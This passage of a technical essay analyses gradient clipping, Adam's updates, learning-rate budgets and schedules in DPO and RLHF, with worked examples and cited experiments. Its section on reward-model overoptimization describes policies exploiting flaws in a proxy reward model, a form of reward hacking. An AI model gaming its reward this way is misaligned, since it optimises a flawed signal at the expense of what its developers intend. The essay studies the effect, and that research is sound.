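Multiplying every gradient by the same constant hardly changes Adam's updates. If the gradient norm is 20 at every step and C = 1, clipping divides every gradient by 20 and leaves the updates almost unchanged. Clipping noticeably affects Adam only when the factor C / ‖g‖ varies from step to step.

Adam therefore has no equivalent of the SGD limit. If each of four billion weights moves by a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the step is about 0.06 long, nearly a third of what the SGD run above could cover in 1,000 steps. Lowering C does not shorten this step unless C is so low that gradients become comparable to ε. C = 1 is not low enough in a model of this size, because a gradient of length 1 spread over four billion weights has a root-mean-square value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per weight, over a thousand times the default ε.

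If the norm varies but exceeds the threshold at every step, Adam receives gradients of equal length. This removes the slowdown that a high ρ2 causes when gradients shrink. In the earlier example, with ρ2 = 0.999, a tenfold drop in the gradient cut the update to 0.125 of the learning rate after 100 steps. If all gradients fall together and clipping is active before and after the drop, Adam's input does not change, so the update stays at the full learning rate and the policy moves eight times as fast as it would without clipping.

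### How one spike slows a weight for hundreds of steps

Rare spikes can have a similar effect. Take a weight that has received a gradient of 1 for thousands of steps, so that m and v both equal 1. It then receives one gradient of 50 and goes back to receiving 1. With ρ1 = 0.9 and ρ2 = 0.999, the spike gives

m = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 50 = 5.9

v = 0.999 · 1 + 0.001 · 2,500 = 3.499

and the weight moves by 5.9 / √3.499 = 3.15 learning rates. If clipping had reduced the spike to 1, the weight would have moved by one learning rate, as at every other step.

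The larger step is only the beginning. After k more steps, the size of the update in learning rates is

(1 + 4.9 · 0.9^k) / √(1 + 2.499 · 0.999^k)

The spike's contribution to the numerator fades within a few dozen steps, but its contribution to the denominator lasts for hundreds. The table covers 500 steps, starting with the spike. The differences compare the weight's total movement with that of a weight whose spike was clipped to 1. All values are in multiples of the learning rate.

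| Steps after the spike | Update, ρ2 = 0.999 | Total difference | Update, ρ2 = 0.95 | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.15 | +2.2 | 0.53 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1.45 | +13 | 0.31 | −7 |
| 100 | 0.55 | −20 | 0.76 | −60 |
| 499 | 0.63 | −182 | 1.00 | −65 |

With ρ2 = 0.999, the unclipped weight is ahead for a little under 60 steps, then falls behind, and by the end it has moved 318 learning rates instead of 500. With ρ2 = 0.95, the spike immediately raises v to 126, so even the first step is smaller than usual, but the step size recovers sooner and the weight ends only 65 learning rates short. Under SGD, the unclipped spike would instead move the weight farther, by the equivalent of 49 extra ordinary steps, and would not affect the size of later steps.

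A spike has a larger effect early in a run. At step 100, v̂ averages over only 100 gradients, so the same spike raises √v̂ to 5.2 instead of 1.9, and the movement lost over 500 steps grows to about 310 learning rates. Many preference-optimization runs last only a few hundred steps, so an early spike could slow the affected weights for the rest of training.

The example also assumes a gradient without noise. If the gradient had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, √v̂ would already be about 10, and a spike of 50 would raise it by only about 1%. A smaller spike also has less effect. In the noiseless example, a spike of 10 reduces the parameter's total movement over 500 steps by only about 10 times the learning rate.

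Finally, the example assumes that the whole gradient grows fiftyfold. This matters because the threshold applies to the norm over all weights. If 10,000 weights each have a gradient of 1, the norm is 100. With C also set to 100, a jump to 50 in a single weight's gradient raises the norm only to 112. Clipping then reduces the spike to 45 rather than 1, and shrinks the other 9,999 gradients by a tenth. Clipping thus prevents the slowdown when a bad batch enlarges the gradient everywhere, but does little about a spike confined to a few weights.

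### Gradient norms in real runs

Pascanu and colleagues advised setting the clipping threshold based on the average gradient norm over many updates. Gradient norms in published preference-tuning runs span several orders of magnitude, so a common threshold such as 1 can clip the gradient at every step of one run and almost never in another.

*Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) reports gradient norms for DRO-V, a method that learns from a fixed dataset with a reward term and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The average norm was 21 without the penalty, 131 with a penalty weight of 0.5 and 257 with a weight of 1, so the penalty produced most of the gradient when it was used. Clipping to a norm of 1 would have divided gradients of these sizes by 21 to 257. If the reward term's gradient keeps its norm of 21 while the total grows to 257, clipping reduces the reward term's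 norm to about 0.08. Under SGD, strengthening the penalty would then slow learning from the reward as well as keep the policy close to the reference model.

For DPO, Kruzhilov reports the average absolute gradient per weight at the start of training. We can use this to estimate a minimum for the gradient norm, because the norm of n numbers is at least √n times their average absolute value. If the run trained all of the model's roughly four billion weights, the norm was at least 0.26 with β = 0.0005 and 1.0 with β = 0.002. The measured gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%, so the estimated minimum is 5 for β = 0.01. For β = 0.1, a common choice, the minimum would be around 50 if the proportionality continues. Clipping at a threshold of 1 would then begin at the first step for ordinary values of β, but perhaps not for very low ones.

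Answer length probably matters too. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all tokens in an answer, and *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) derives an upper bound on the DPO gradient norm that is proportional to β and to answer length. The bound also rises with the variance of the model's preferences across pairs of answers to the same prompt. This suggests that a clipping threshold chosen on short dialogues may not suit long essays, although an upper bound doesn't show that long answers always produce large gradients.

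In reinforcement learning, by contrast, clipping may rarely take effect. In the coding run that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the highest values of √v̂ were about 10⁻⁵. Even if √v̂ were that high for every weight in an eight-billion-weight model, the gradient norm would be only about 0.9, so a threshold of 1 would seldom have been active in such a run.

### Training with clipping switched off

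No published experiment appears to have varied only the max norm in DPO. The most informative test of clipping in a related setting is *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, which trained a one-billion-parameter student model to imitate an eight-billion-parameter teacher on three reasoning tasks. Its main runs lasted 150 steps and used AdamW with ρ2 = 0.999 and a clipping threshold of 1. On the arithmetic puzzles, every logged gradient norm exceeded the threshold.

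The study compared two losses, forward KL and reverse KL, defined here as KL(teacher ‖ student) and KL(student ‖ teacher) respectively. The derivative of forward KL with respect to each of the student's raw token scores always lies between −1 and 1. The derivative of reverse KL contains log(student probability / teacher probability), which has no upper limit. As a result, reverse KL produced larger and more variable gradients, with pronounced spikes early in training.

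When the researchers repeated the puzzle runs without clipping at learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, training with reverse KL became unstable and its final accuracy fell substantially. Forward KL still worked well at the higher learning rates, particularly when the teacher wrote the training answers. We would expect this difference with Adam, because clipping divides the steadier forward-KL gradients by a similar number at each step, and Adam mostly cancels that division. The spikes in reverse-KL gradients make the clipping factor vary more between steps.

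The paper offers the same kind of explanation, in which a spike first pulls m toward an unusual batch and then inflates v, weakening the updates that would correct the damage. The damage may be greater for a student that generates its own training answers, because one bad update also lowers the quality of the answers it learns from next. The paper does not report measurements of v, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

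The learning rate had a much larger effect on forgetting, which the study measured as the drop in average score on seven unrelated benchmarks. The table gives results from the main runs across all three tasks, with clipping on.

| Learning rate | Change in score on unrelated benchmarks | Weights that moved by less than 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | at most 1.3 points | 85–90% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | −11 to −14 points | 52–60% |

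With forward KL, accuracy on the target tasks was 71–73% at both learning rates, so the higher rate was not necessary for good performance. The learning rate mattered most in the puzzle runs without clipping, where students trained with forward KL on their own answers also did particularly badly on the unrelated benchmarks. A longer experiment of 1,000 steps on mathematics problems, with clipping on, gave a similar result. The average score on unrelated benchmarks stayed near 41% at the lower learning rate and fell to 34–36% at the higher one, with one run per condition.

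Without clipping, a gradient spike may ruin performance on the target task and then keep the weights from moving far, because it inflates Adam's second-moment estimate v and so shrinks later updates. Such a run would show little forgetting because training had failed.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train language-model agents on a question-answering task. Without gradient clipping, performance collapsed shortly after its peak. Clipping delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The paper's method, which reduces updates from batches dominated by unreliable old samples, was stable and reached similar final performance with or without clipping. This suggests that clipping eased a symptom of PPO's instability without removing the cause.

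*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) describes gradient clipping and the KL penalty as two common ways to keep a policy near its reference model, but found that neither had much effect on the share of weights that changed. That share is a poor measure of policy drift, especially in bfloat16, which all the paper's models used, so the finding is little evidence of whether clipping lowers KL.

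*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) has the closest thing to a test of DPO itself without clipping. Rho fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts with gradient clipping disabled. To provoke instability, Rho also flipped the labels of 30% of the training pairs, picking pairs where a reward model strongly favored one answer. Gradient norms stayed stable under ordinary DPO. They rose by orders of magnitude in a variant that multiplies each pair's loss by a weight based on the reward model, when Rho removed the cap on those weights.

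DPO was stable here because the derivative of its loss with respect to the margin, −βσ(−βΔ), never exceeds β in size. This makes it more like forward KL than reverse KL. *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (2025), which used DPO and a related method on biomedical data, also calls gradient clipping optional and reports no instability due to preference optimization. So clipping probably matters less for stability in DPO than in reverse-KL distillation or PPO. But stable gradient norms can still be far above the clipping threshold, and Rho did not compare the resulting policy with one trained with clipping.

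### Mislabeled pairs

Annotators sometimes mark the worse answer as preferred. Clipping could plausibly help here, since a wrong label can produce a large gradient once the policy has learned what people usually prefer. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) describes clipping as an implicit regularizer that practitioners use to handle wrong labels.

*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) shows that clipping does not protect against label noise in general. For a linear classifier trained with SGD on one example at a time, clipping is equivalent to replacing the loss curve with a straight line wherever it is steeper than the threshold allows. A badly misclassified example therefore still has a constant pull on the model, even if its label is wrong. For any threshold, there is a dataset that a linear classifier could separate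 perfectly, but on which random label errors make the classifier that minimizes the clipped loss no better than guessing. This is a worst case, and Menon and colleagues expect real datasets and nonlinear models to suffer less.

They also proposed an alternative that caps the derivative of the loss with respect to the predicted probability. An example's gradient then shrinks to zero as the model becomes confident that the example's label is wrong. The table compares test accuracy on three image-classification datasets, with correct labels and with random errors in 60% of the training labels.

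| Dataset and optimizer | Label errors | No clipping | Gradient clipping, C = 0.1 | Capped probability derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Adam | 0% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, Adam | 60% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 0% | 92.4% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 60% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-100, SGD | 0% | 66.6% | 28.8% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-100, SGD | 60% | 11.4% | 9.0% | 18.5% |

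Menon and colleagues tested nine settings with wrong labels, including error rates of 20% and 40%. Gradient clipping improved accuracy in two of them, and the alternative improved it in all nine. The comparison was not quite fair, because they used a single clipping threshold but chose between two settings for the alternative on noisy validation data, though the gaps are large.

On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, clipping reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 28.8%, probably because a threshold of 0.1 made the SGD steps too short for the model to learn the task. On MNIST, where the optimizer was Adam, the same threshold reduced accuracy by 0.1 points. Clipping under SGD can therefore restrain learning very strongly, but it does so for correct labels as well as wrong ones.

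The analysis carries over to DPO fairly directly. When a pair is mislabeled and the policy has learned to favor the truly better answer, the pair's margin Δ is negative. For strongly negative margins, the DPO loss is almost a straight line with slope −β, the same shape that clipping produces. With β = 0.1, a mislabeled pair at Δ = −29 has a gradient multiplier of about 0.095, roughly 18 times the multiplier of about 0.005 for a correctly labeled pair at Δ = 29.

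Clipping the gradient of the whole batch doesn't change this ratio, since it shrinks both contributions by the same factor. Capping the probability derivative at 10 would change it, reducing the mislabeled pair's multiplier to about 0.05 at Δ = −29 and to 0.0025 at Δ = −60. But a correctly labeled pair on which the policy is confidently wrong would also lose its influence.

### Clipping each example for privacy

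Private preference training clips each pair's gradient before combining the gradients. Prompts and answers can contain medical or other personal details, and differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) explains that methods protecting the whole record, including private versions of DPO, typically rely on noisy gradient training such as DP-SGD. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each pair, clips it to a maximum length of C, sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise proportional to C. Since no pair can contribute more than C to the sum, the noise can hide whether a particular pair was in the data.

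Unlike ordinary clipping, this can change the direction of the update. Suppose a batch contains three correctly labeled pairs at Δ = 29 and one mislabeled pair at Δ = −29. For simplicity, assume that the margin gradient has length 100 for each pair and that the mislabeled pair's gradient points in exactly the opposite direction from the others. With β = 0.1, the gradients are about +0.52 for each correct pair and −9.5 for the mislabeled pair.

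| C = 1 | Correct pairs, total | Mislabeled pair | Average over the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | +1.56 | −9.48 | −1.98 |
| Clipping the batch average | +1.56 | −9.48 | −1.00 |
| Clipping each pair | +1.56 | −1.00 | +0.14 |

Only clipping each pair's gradient moves the policy in the right direction, but it gives limited protection against wrong labels. At the start of training, all four multipliers are 0.05 and every pair has a gradient of length 5. Clipping reduces each to 1, so a wrong label still counts as much as a right one. The negative result of Menon and colleagues also applies more directly to per-pair clipping than to clipping ordinary batches, because they analyzed training on one example at a time.

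In a large model, the noise can be larger than the signal. If the noise has a standard deviation of C = 1 on each of four billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 63,000, while the sum of the clipped gradients from 1,000 pairs has a length of at most 1,000. Lowering C doesn't help, because it shrinks the noise and the limit on the signal by the same factor. With Adam, C cancels almost completely out of the update if every pair's gradient norm exceeds C.

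Cho and Sun warn that adding privacy noise when training the policy can make it worse than the reference model. They train only the reward model privately and use it to choose among the reference model's answers. With a two-billion-parameter model and a public human-preference dataset, their method outperformed existing private methods at every privacy level they tested. The policy's weights do not change, but selecting high-scoring answers still changes the distribution of answers that users receive.

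## Learning rate, schedule and length of the run

Adam usually moves each weight by the learning rate or less at every step, whatever the scale of the loss. The learning rates of all the steps in a run therefore add up to a rough ceiling on how far any weight can move:

|θ_T − θ_0| ≲ η_1 + η_2 + … + η_T = B

This sum, B, is the learning-rate budget. Under clipped SGD, B times the max norm limits the length of the total weight change. Under Adam, B limits the change in each weight separately.

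A DPO run on about 61,000 preference pairs in batches of 128 takes 480 steps. If the learning rate rises linearly to 5 × 10⁻⁷ over the first 48 steps (a 10% warmup), it averages half its peak during warmup, so those steps count as 24 steps at the peak rate. Linear or half-cosine decay to zero over the other 432 steps also averages half the peak and adds 216, for a total of 240. The budget is then 240 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the rate instead stays constant after warmup, the total is 24 + 432 = 456 and the budget is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴.

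| Schedule after warmup | Budget | Share used by step 240 | Share used in the last 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decay to zero | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 72% | 1.1% |
| Cosine decay to zero | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 78% | 0.2% |
| Constant | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 47% | 10.5% |

A budget of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ allows a typical weight of 0.02 to change by 0.6%, which is almost exactly the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values at that size. Even with a 32-bit copy of the weights, a weight that used half its budget would have only about an even chance of ending on a different bfloat16 value.

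Many weights move much less than half of the ceiling. Under linear decay, a weight whose gradient is pure noise ends about 6 × 10⁻⁶ from where it started, or 5% of the ceiling.

The schedule can change KL substantially because KL grows roughly with the square of a small weight change. If the weights keep moving in the same direction, the constant schedule yields (456/240)² ≈ 3.6 times the KL of linear decay. If they move randomly, the ratio is about 2.8. Two teams could therefore report the same loss, data and peak learning rate but differ threefold in policy drift because only one used decay.

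Batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the data) also change the budget. Doubling the batch to 256 pairs halves the steps per epoch, which halves the budget unless a higher learning rate compensates.

### What warmup and decay each do

Warmup has little effect on the total budget, which would be only 5% larger if the constant schedule started at its full rate. It matters more in the first few steps, when Adam's averages include too few gradients to separate signal from noise. On the first step, m̂ / √v̂ is 1 or −1 for every weight, even one whose gradient is all noise. After enough steps for the averages to settle, the typical size of that ratio for a pure-noise weight is √((1 − ρ1)/(1 + ρ1)), or 0.23 with ρ1 = 0.9. Without warmup, Adam would therefore take a step several times too large in a direction determined by a single batch.

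Warmup doesn't replace clipping. A gradient spike at step 10 moves the weights very little because the learning rate is still low, but without clipping, the spike can still shrink the later updates at the peak rate, which matter most.

Decay halves the budget in this example and also makes the final checkpoint less noisy. At a constant rate, noise keeps moving the weights until the last step, so the final checkpoint depends partly on the last few batches. Decay shrinks this jitter. In DPO, it also brings the policy to a stop even if the loss has no minimum. With linear decay, only 1.1% of the budget remains for the last tenth of the steps, so a margin that levels off near the end of a run is weak evidence of convergence.

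The schedule also makes "trained for 240 steps" ambiguous. A checkpoint from halfway through the 480-step linear run has used 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ of budget, while a separate 240-step run with its own warmup and decay uses 6 × 10⁻⁵ in total.

### Why stopping early resembles a penalty on distance

Suppose the loss is quadratic, and consider a single direction in weight space in which the loss has curvature h and its minimum lies a distance D from the starting point. Plain gradient descent with small steps and a total budget of B moves the weights by

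D · (1 − e^(−hB))

Now train to convergence instead, but add a penalty of (α/2) · (distance from the start)² to the loss. The minimum moves to

D · h / (h + α)

With α = 1/B, the two results are close:

| hB | Moved by stopping early | Moved with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% of D | 9.1% of D |
| 1 | 63% of D | 50% of D |
| 10 | over 99.9% of D | 91% of D |

Both procedures let the weights move most of the way in steep directions, where the data strongly affect the loss, and keep them near their starting values in flat ones. Doubling the learning-rate budget has roughly the same effect as halving the penalty.

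Early stopping is less like a distance penalty under Adam, which moves a weight at about the same speed in steep and flat directions if the gradient is steady. Suppose two weights, with curvatures of 1 and 100, each start 0.001 from their best values. If each can move at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ during the run, neither covers more than 12% of the way. A distance penalty that let the first weight cover 12% would let the second cover 93%. Stopping Adam early is therefore more like capping the largest change in any weight.

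DPO departs further from the quadratic case, because each additional epoch can increase the margin. Adding a distance penalty would give the loss a minimum at a finite distance, and longer training would not take the policy past it. A penalty on weight distance also differs from a KL penalty.

### Early stopping and the KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared early stopping with an explicit KL penalty. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained policies against a proxy with PPO and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

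The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the policy continued to move away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was close to

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Past that point, more training makes the answers worse by the gold model's standard, so a limit on drift improves the policy even if nobody cares about its old skills.

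Gao and colleagues found that varying the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL. A stronger penalty only made the score level off sooner, which they call "akin to early stopping". They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

At equal KL, however, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores than the policies from shorter runs, with no gain in gold score, so they had learned more of what the proxy wrongly rewards. This is possibly because a penalized run needs more steps to reach the same KL, which gives the policy longer to learn to exploit the proxy's flaws. With a near-perfect proxy, the gold scores should differ too, since a higher proxy score would then mean a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

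They also found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. KL would grow this way if the weights moved at a steady speed in a consistent direction.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the overoptimization curve to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. When win rates judged by GPT-4 replaced the gold score, the same formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. DPO training can therefore also run too long.

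Other experiments suggest that the effect of drift depends on the training method as well as the amount. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that steers the policy toward answers for which the reward model is reliable. The gold score began to fall at a fairly short KL distance with the penalties, but did not show this decline at larger distances with the other method. If the same KL value can coincide with a rising score under one method and a falling score under another, no single distance is a safe stopping point for all methods.

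The path that training takes also seems to affect the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. For comparison, the researchers kept the original reference and divided the penalty's weight by 2 in the second round, by 3 in the third, and so on. If every round ran to convergence, both procedures would have the same best policy. In practice, the shrinking penalty beat a fixed one but did worse than replacing the reference.

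A KL penalty was still the most popular regularizer in RLHF in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), but some large reinforcement learning runs now omit it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two such cases and argues that a limit on KL contains the damage from a faulty reward without fixing the reward. The same is true of a small learning-rate budget, which matters more as a restraint when the loss has no KL penalty.

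### A grid of learning rates for DPO

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained 142 models with DPO, using different combinations of learning rate and β. Their main experiment used five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on demonstrations, then ran DPO for one epoch (about 2,031 steps) on 258,622 preference pairs from the Dolci dataset. They tested the same nine combinations at every size, with learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ and β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, plus one to nine further combinations per size.

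Mahadik and colleagues kept all other settings the same throughout the main experiment: AdamW with decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, an ε of 10⁻⁸, no weight decay, a maximum gradient norm of 1, batches of 128 pairs, and linear decay after a 10% warmup. With this schedule, the budget is about half the peak learning rate times the number of steps, so a peak of 10⁻⁶ gives a budget of 0.001.

They measured chat quality with four benchmarks judged by another language model, one of which gives Elo ratings. At four billion parameters, the best and worst combinations of learning rate and β were about 295 Elo points apart, which means the best would win 84.5% of direct comparisons. DPO improved on the starting checkpoint by only 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate, and the worst combinations scored below that checkpoint. Both settings varied, so the 295-point gap is not due to the learning rate alone.

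Seven other benchmarks tested skills such as mathematics, common sense and following exact instructions. The table gives the learning rate of the best combination for each group of benchmarks at each size.

| Model size | Best rate for chat | Budget | Best rate for other skills | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0081 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0041 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0041 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0081 |
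| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0020 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0041 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0004 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0041 |

For chat, the larger models did best with a learning rate a tenth or a twentieth of the rate that suited the small ones. Several of these rates were the lowest or highest tested, so the true optimum may lie outside the tested range.

The results for the other skills are harder to interpret. If drift mainly damaged old abilities, a small budget should have protected them, yet for models of 4B and larger, these benchmarks favored a rate five to ten times higher than the chat benchmarks did. This may be partly because the seven tests have little in common. The average correlation between their rankings of the combinations was between −0.10 and 0.27, depending on model size, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the chat benchmarks. Mahadik and colleagues also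 didn't measure KL, so we know how far the budgets allowed the weights to move but not how far the policies moved.

### Why settings transferred so poorly

A common shortcut is to tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a larger one. Mahadik and colleagues tested this by measuring regret, which is 0 for the best combination of settings at a given model size and 1 for the worst. Over all eleven benchmarks, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 was the best of the nine shared combinations at both 0.6B and 1.7B. Its regret was 0.997 at 4B, almost the worst possible, but only 0.287 at 8B, so regret doesn't simply increase with the difference in model size.

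On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the combinations were similar between the two smallest models and among the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Rankings also differed between model families, with a correlation of −0.40 between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The 0.6B results deserve some caution because two judge models disagreed about which combinations were better at that size (correlation −0.27), though they agreed closely at every larger size (0.90 or more). Each combination also had only one training run, so some differences in ranking may be due to chance.

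Mahadik and colleagues then repeated the nine shared combinations on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. They conclude that good settings for one dataset may be bad for another. But the runs on UltraFeedback were also much shorter, because one epoch of 60,000 pairs takes only about 469 steps. Adding the budgets to their results changes the picture:

| Model size | Best on Dolci (rate, β) | Budget | Best on UltraFeedback (rate, β) | Budget | Regret of Dolci settings on UltraFeedback |
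|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.0041 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.0041 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.0009 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.0020 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.0009 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.0010 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.0010 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, where transfer failed completely, the best learning rates differ by a factor of four but the budgets are nearly equal. The larger models may have needed about the same total movement on both datasets, which the shorter run could reach only with a higher learning rate. This can't be the whole explanation, since β changed too and the best budgets at the smaller sizes don't match. The best UltraFeedback settings also all use the highest learning rate tested, so a wider grid might have changed them. The experiment varied the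 data and the length of the run together, and training on 60,000 Dolci pairs would separate their effects.

### Validation loss as a guide

Choosing the combination with the lowest validation loss worked badly. The average regret was 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the others, and at 0.6B the chosen combination was the worst for chat. Differences in β explain only some of this, because even among runs with the same β, the correlation between low loss and good overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

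In an earlier set of runs, Mahadik and colleagues used a search algorithm to find the learning rate and β with the lowest validation loss. At 1.7B, the search selected a rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten times the best rate for chat in the main experiment, and the resulting model ranked 16th of 18 on the chat benchmarks. These runs began from differently trained checkpoints, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that the search selected a higher one. If a larger margin keeps lowering the loss on new pairs, a search on that loss will favor settings that move the policy far.

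Short trial runs of the target model were a better guide. After 600 steps, about 30% of the run, the ranking of combinations correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. With linear decay, the learning rate summed over those steps is about 45% of the full run's total, so these checkpoints are further along than the step count suggests. In simulations based on the finished runs, search methods that learn from earlier trials also beat random search if they had enough computing time to get past their first few random guesses.

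### Safety after further fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a chat model again after its safety training, for instance to improve it at a particular job. Even harmless training data can then make the model more willing to answer dangerous requests. This later training is usually supervised, without preference pairs, but it shows how the learning rate and run length affect behavior that preference optimization helped to create.

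In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor optimizer settings cause much of the safety loss from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and then tested it on 520 harmful requests. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and small batches, settings taken from earlier work, the model gave unsafe responses to 16.0% of the requests. With the best learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation steps (batches whose gradients are combined before each update), it gave unsafe responses to 4.6%. Its score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10.

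Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger batches to smoother, more stable training. A simpler explanation is that larger batches reduce the learning-rate budget. One epoch on Dolly takes about 900 steps with batches of 16 but only 56 with batches of 256. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the budgets are 0.018 and 0.0011. Gradient accumulation reduces the number of updates in the same way. The researchers trained some of the slower runs for more epochs, but even five epochs at the larger batch size have less than a third of the budget of one epoch at the smaller. The comparison therefore can't show whether larger batches help because the gradients are smoother or because the weights move less.

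Several of their other results do suggest that distance from the original weights matters. Models whose weights had moved farther tended to give more unsafe responses. Adding random noise to the original model's weights destroyed its refusals before doing much harm to its general usefulness. Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights equally with the original ones reduced unsafe responses to below 3%.

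In one contrary result, training for more epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ lowered unsafe responses from 15.6% to 8.6%, even though it increased the budget. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, unsafe responses stayed high regardless of the length of the run. The budget is only an upper limit, and a longer run at a moderate rate can evidently produce a safer model than a short one.

Kim and colleagues also propose a form of weight averaging. They keep a running average of the weights:

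θ̄_t = a · θ̄_{t−1} + (1 − a) · θ_t

It reduced unsafe responses to about 3%. The table compares it with other approaches for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on Dolly. Jailbreaks are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals.

| Method | Unsafe responses, plain requests | Unsafe responses, jailbreaks | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5 |
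| Best tuned settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8 |
| Gradient clipping | 9.6% | 50.0% | 73.3 |
| LoRA | 3.7% | 44.4% | 73.3 |
| Weight averaging | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0 |

Tuning helped much less against jailbreaks than against plain harmful requests, and it lowered the score on harmless requests. The figures for plain harmful requests come from searching responses for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that refuses more often looks safer whether or not its refusals are sensible.

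The averaging formula as written can't explain why the method worked. The best result came from a = 0.25, but with that value the original weights make up about a millionth of the average after ten steps, so the average would be almost identical to the latest weights. The results for other values fit better with a method that keeps pulling the model back toward its original weights. With a = 0.4, unsafe responses fell to zero but the score for following instructions dropped to 3.29. With a = 0.01, 10.2% of responses were unsafe.

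Adding an explicit penalty on large weight changes to the loss had surprisingly little effect on safety. It lowered unsafe responses only from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and not at all on another dataset, Alpaca, and it made the model less useful on both. The optimizer settings preserved safety better in these results, but Kim and colleagues report only one result per dataset for the penalty, so a different penalty strength might have done better.

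The choice of data mattered at least as much as the settings. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another collection of harmless instructions, the model gave no unsafe responses to the same requests.

### Safety loss at a low learning rate

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a useful test of the claim that careful settings are enough. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, programming and translation, with learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. All three models lost much more safety at the higher rate, which supports Kim and colleagues. But Mistral-7B became substantially less safe even at the lower rate. It had weaker safeguards to begin with, giving unsafe responses to 65.5% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, compared with 12.8% for Llama 3 and 9.5% for Qwen2.5.

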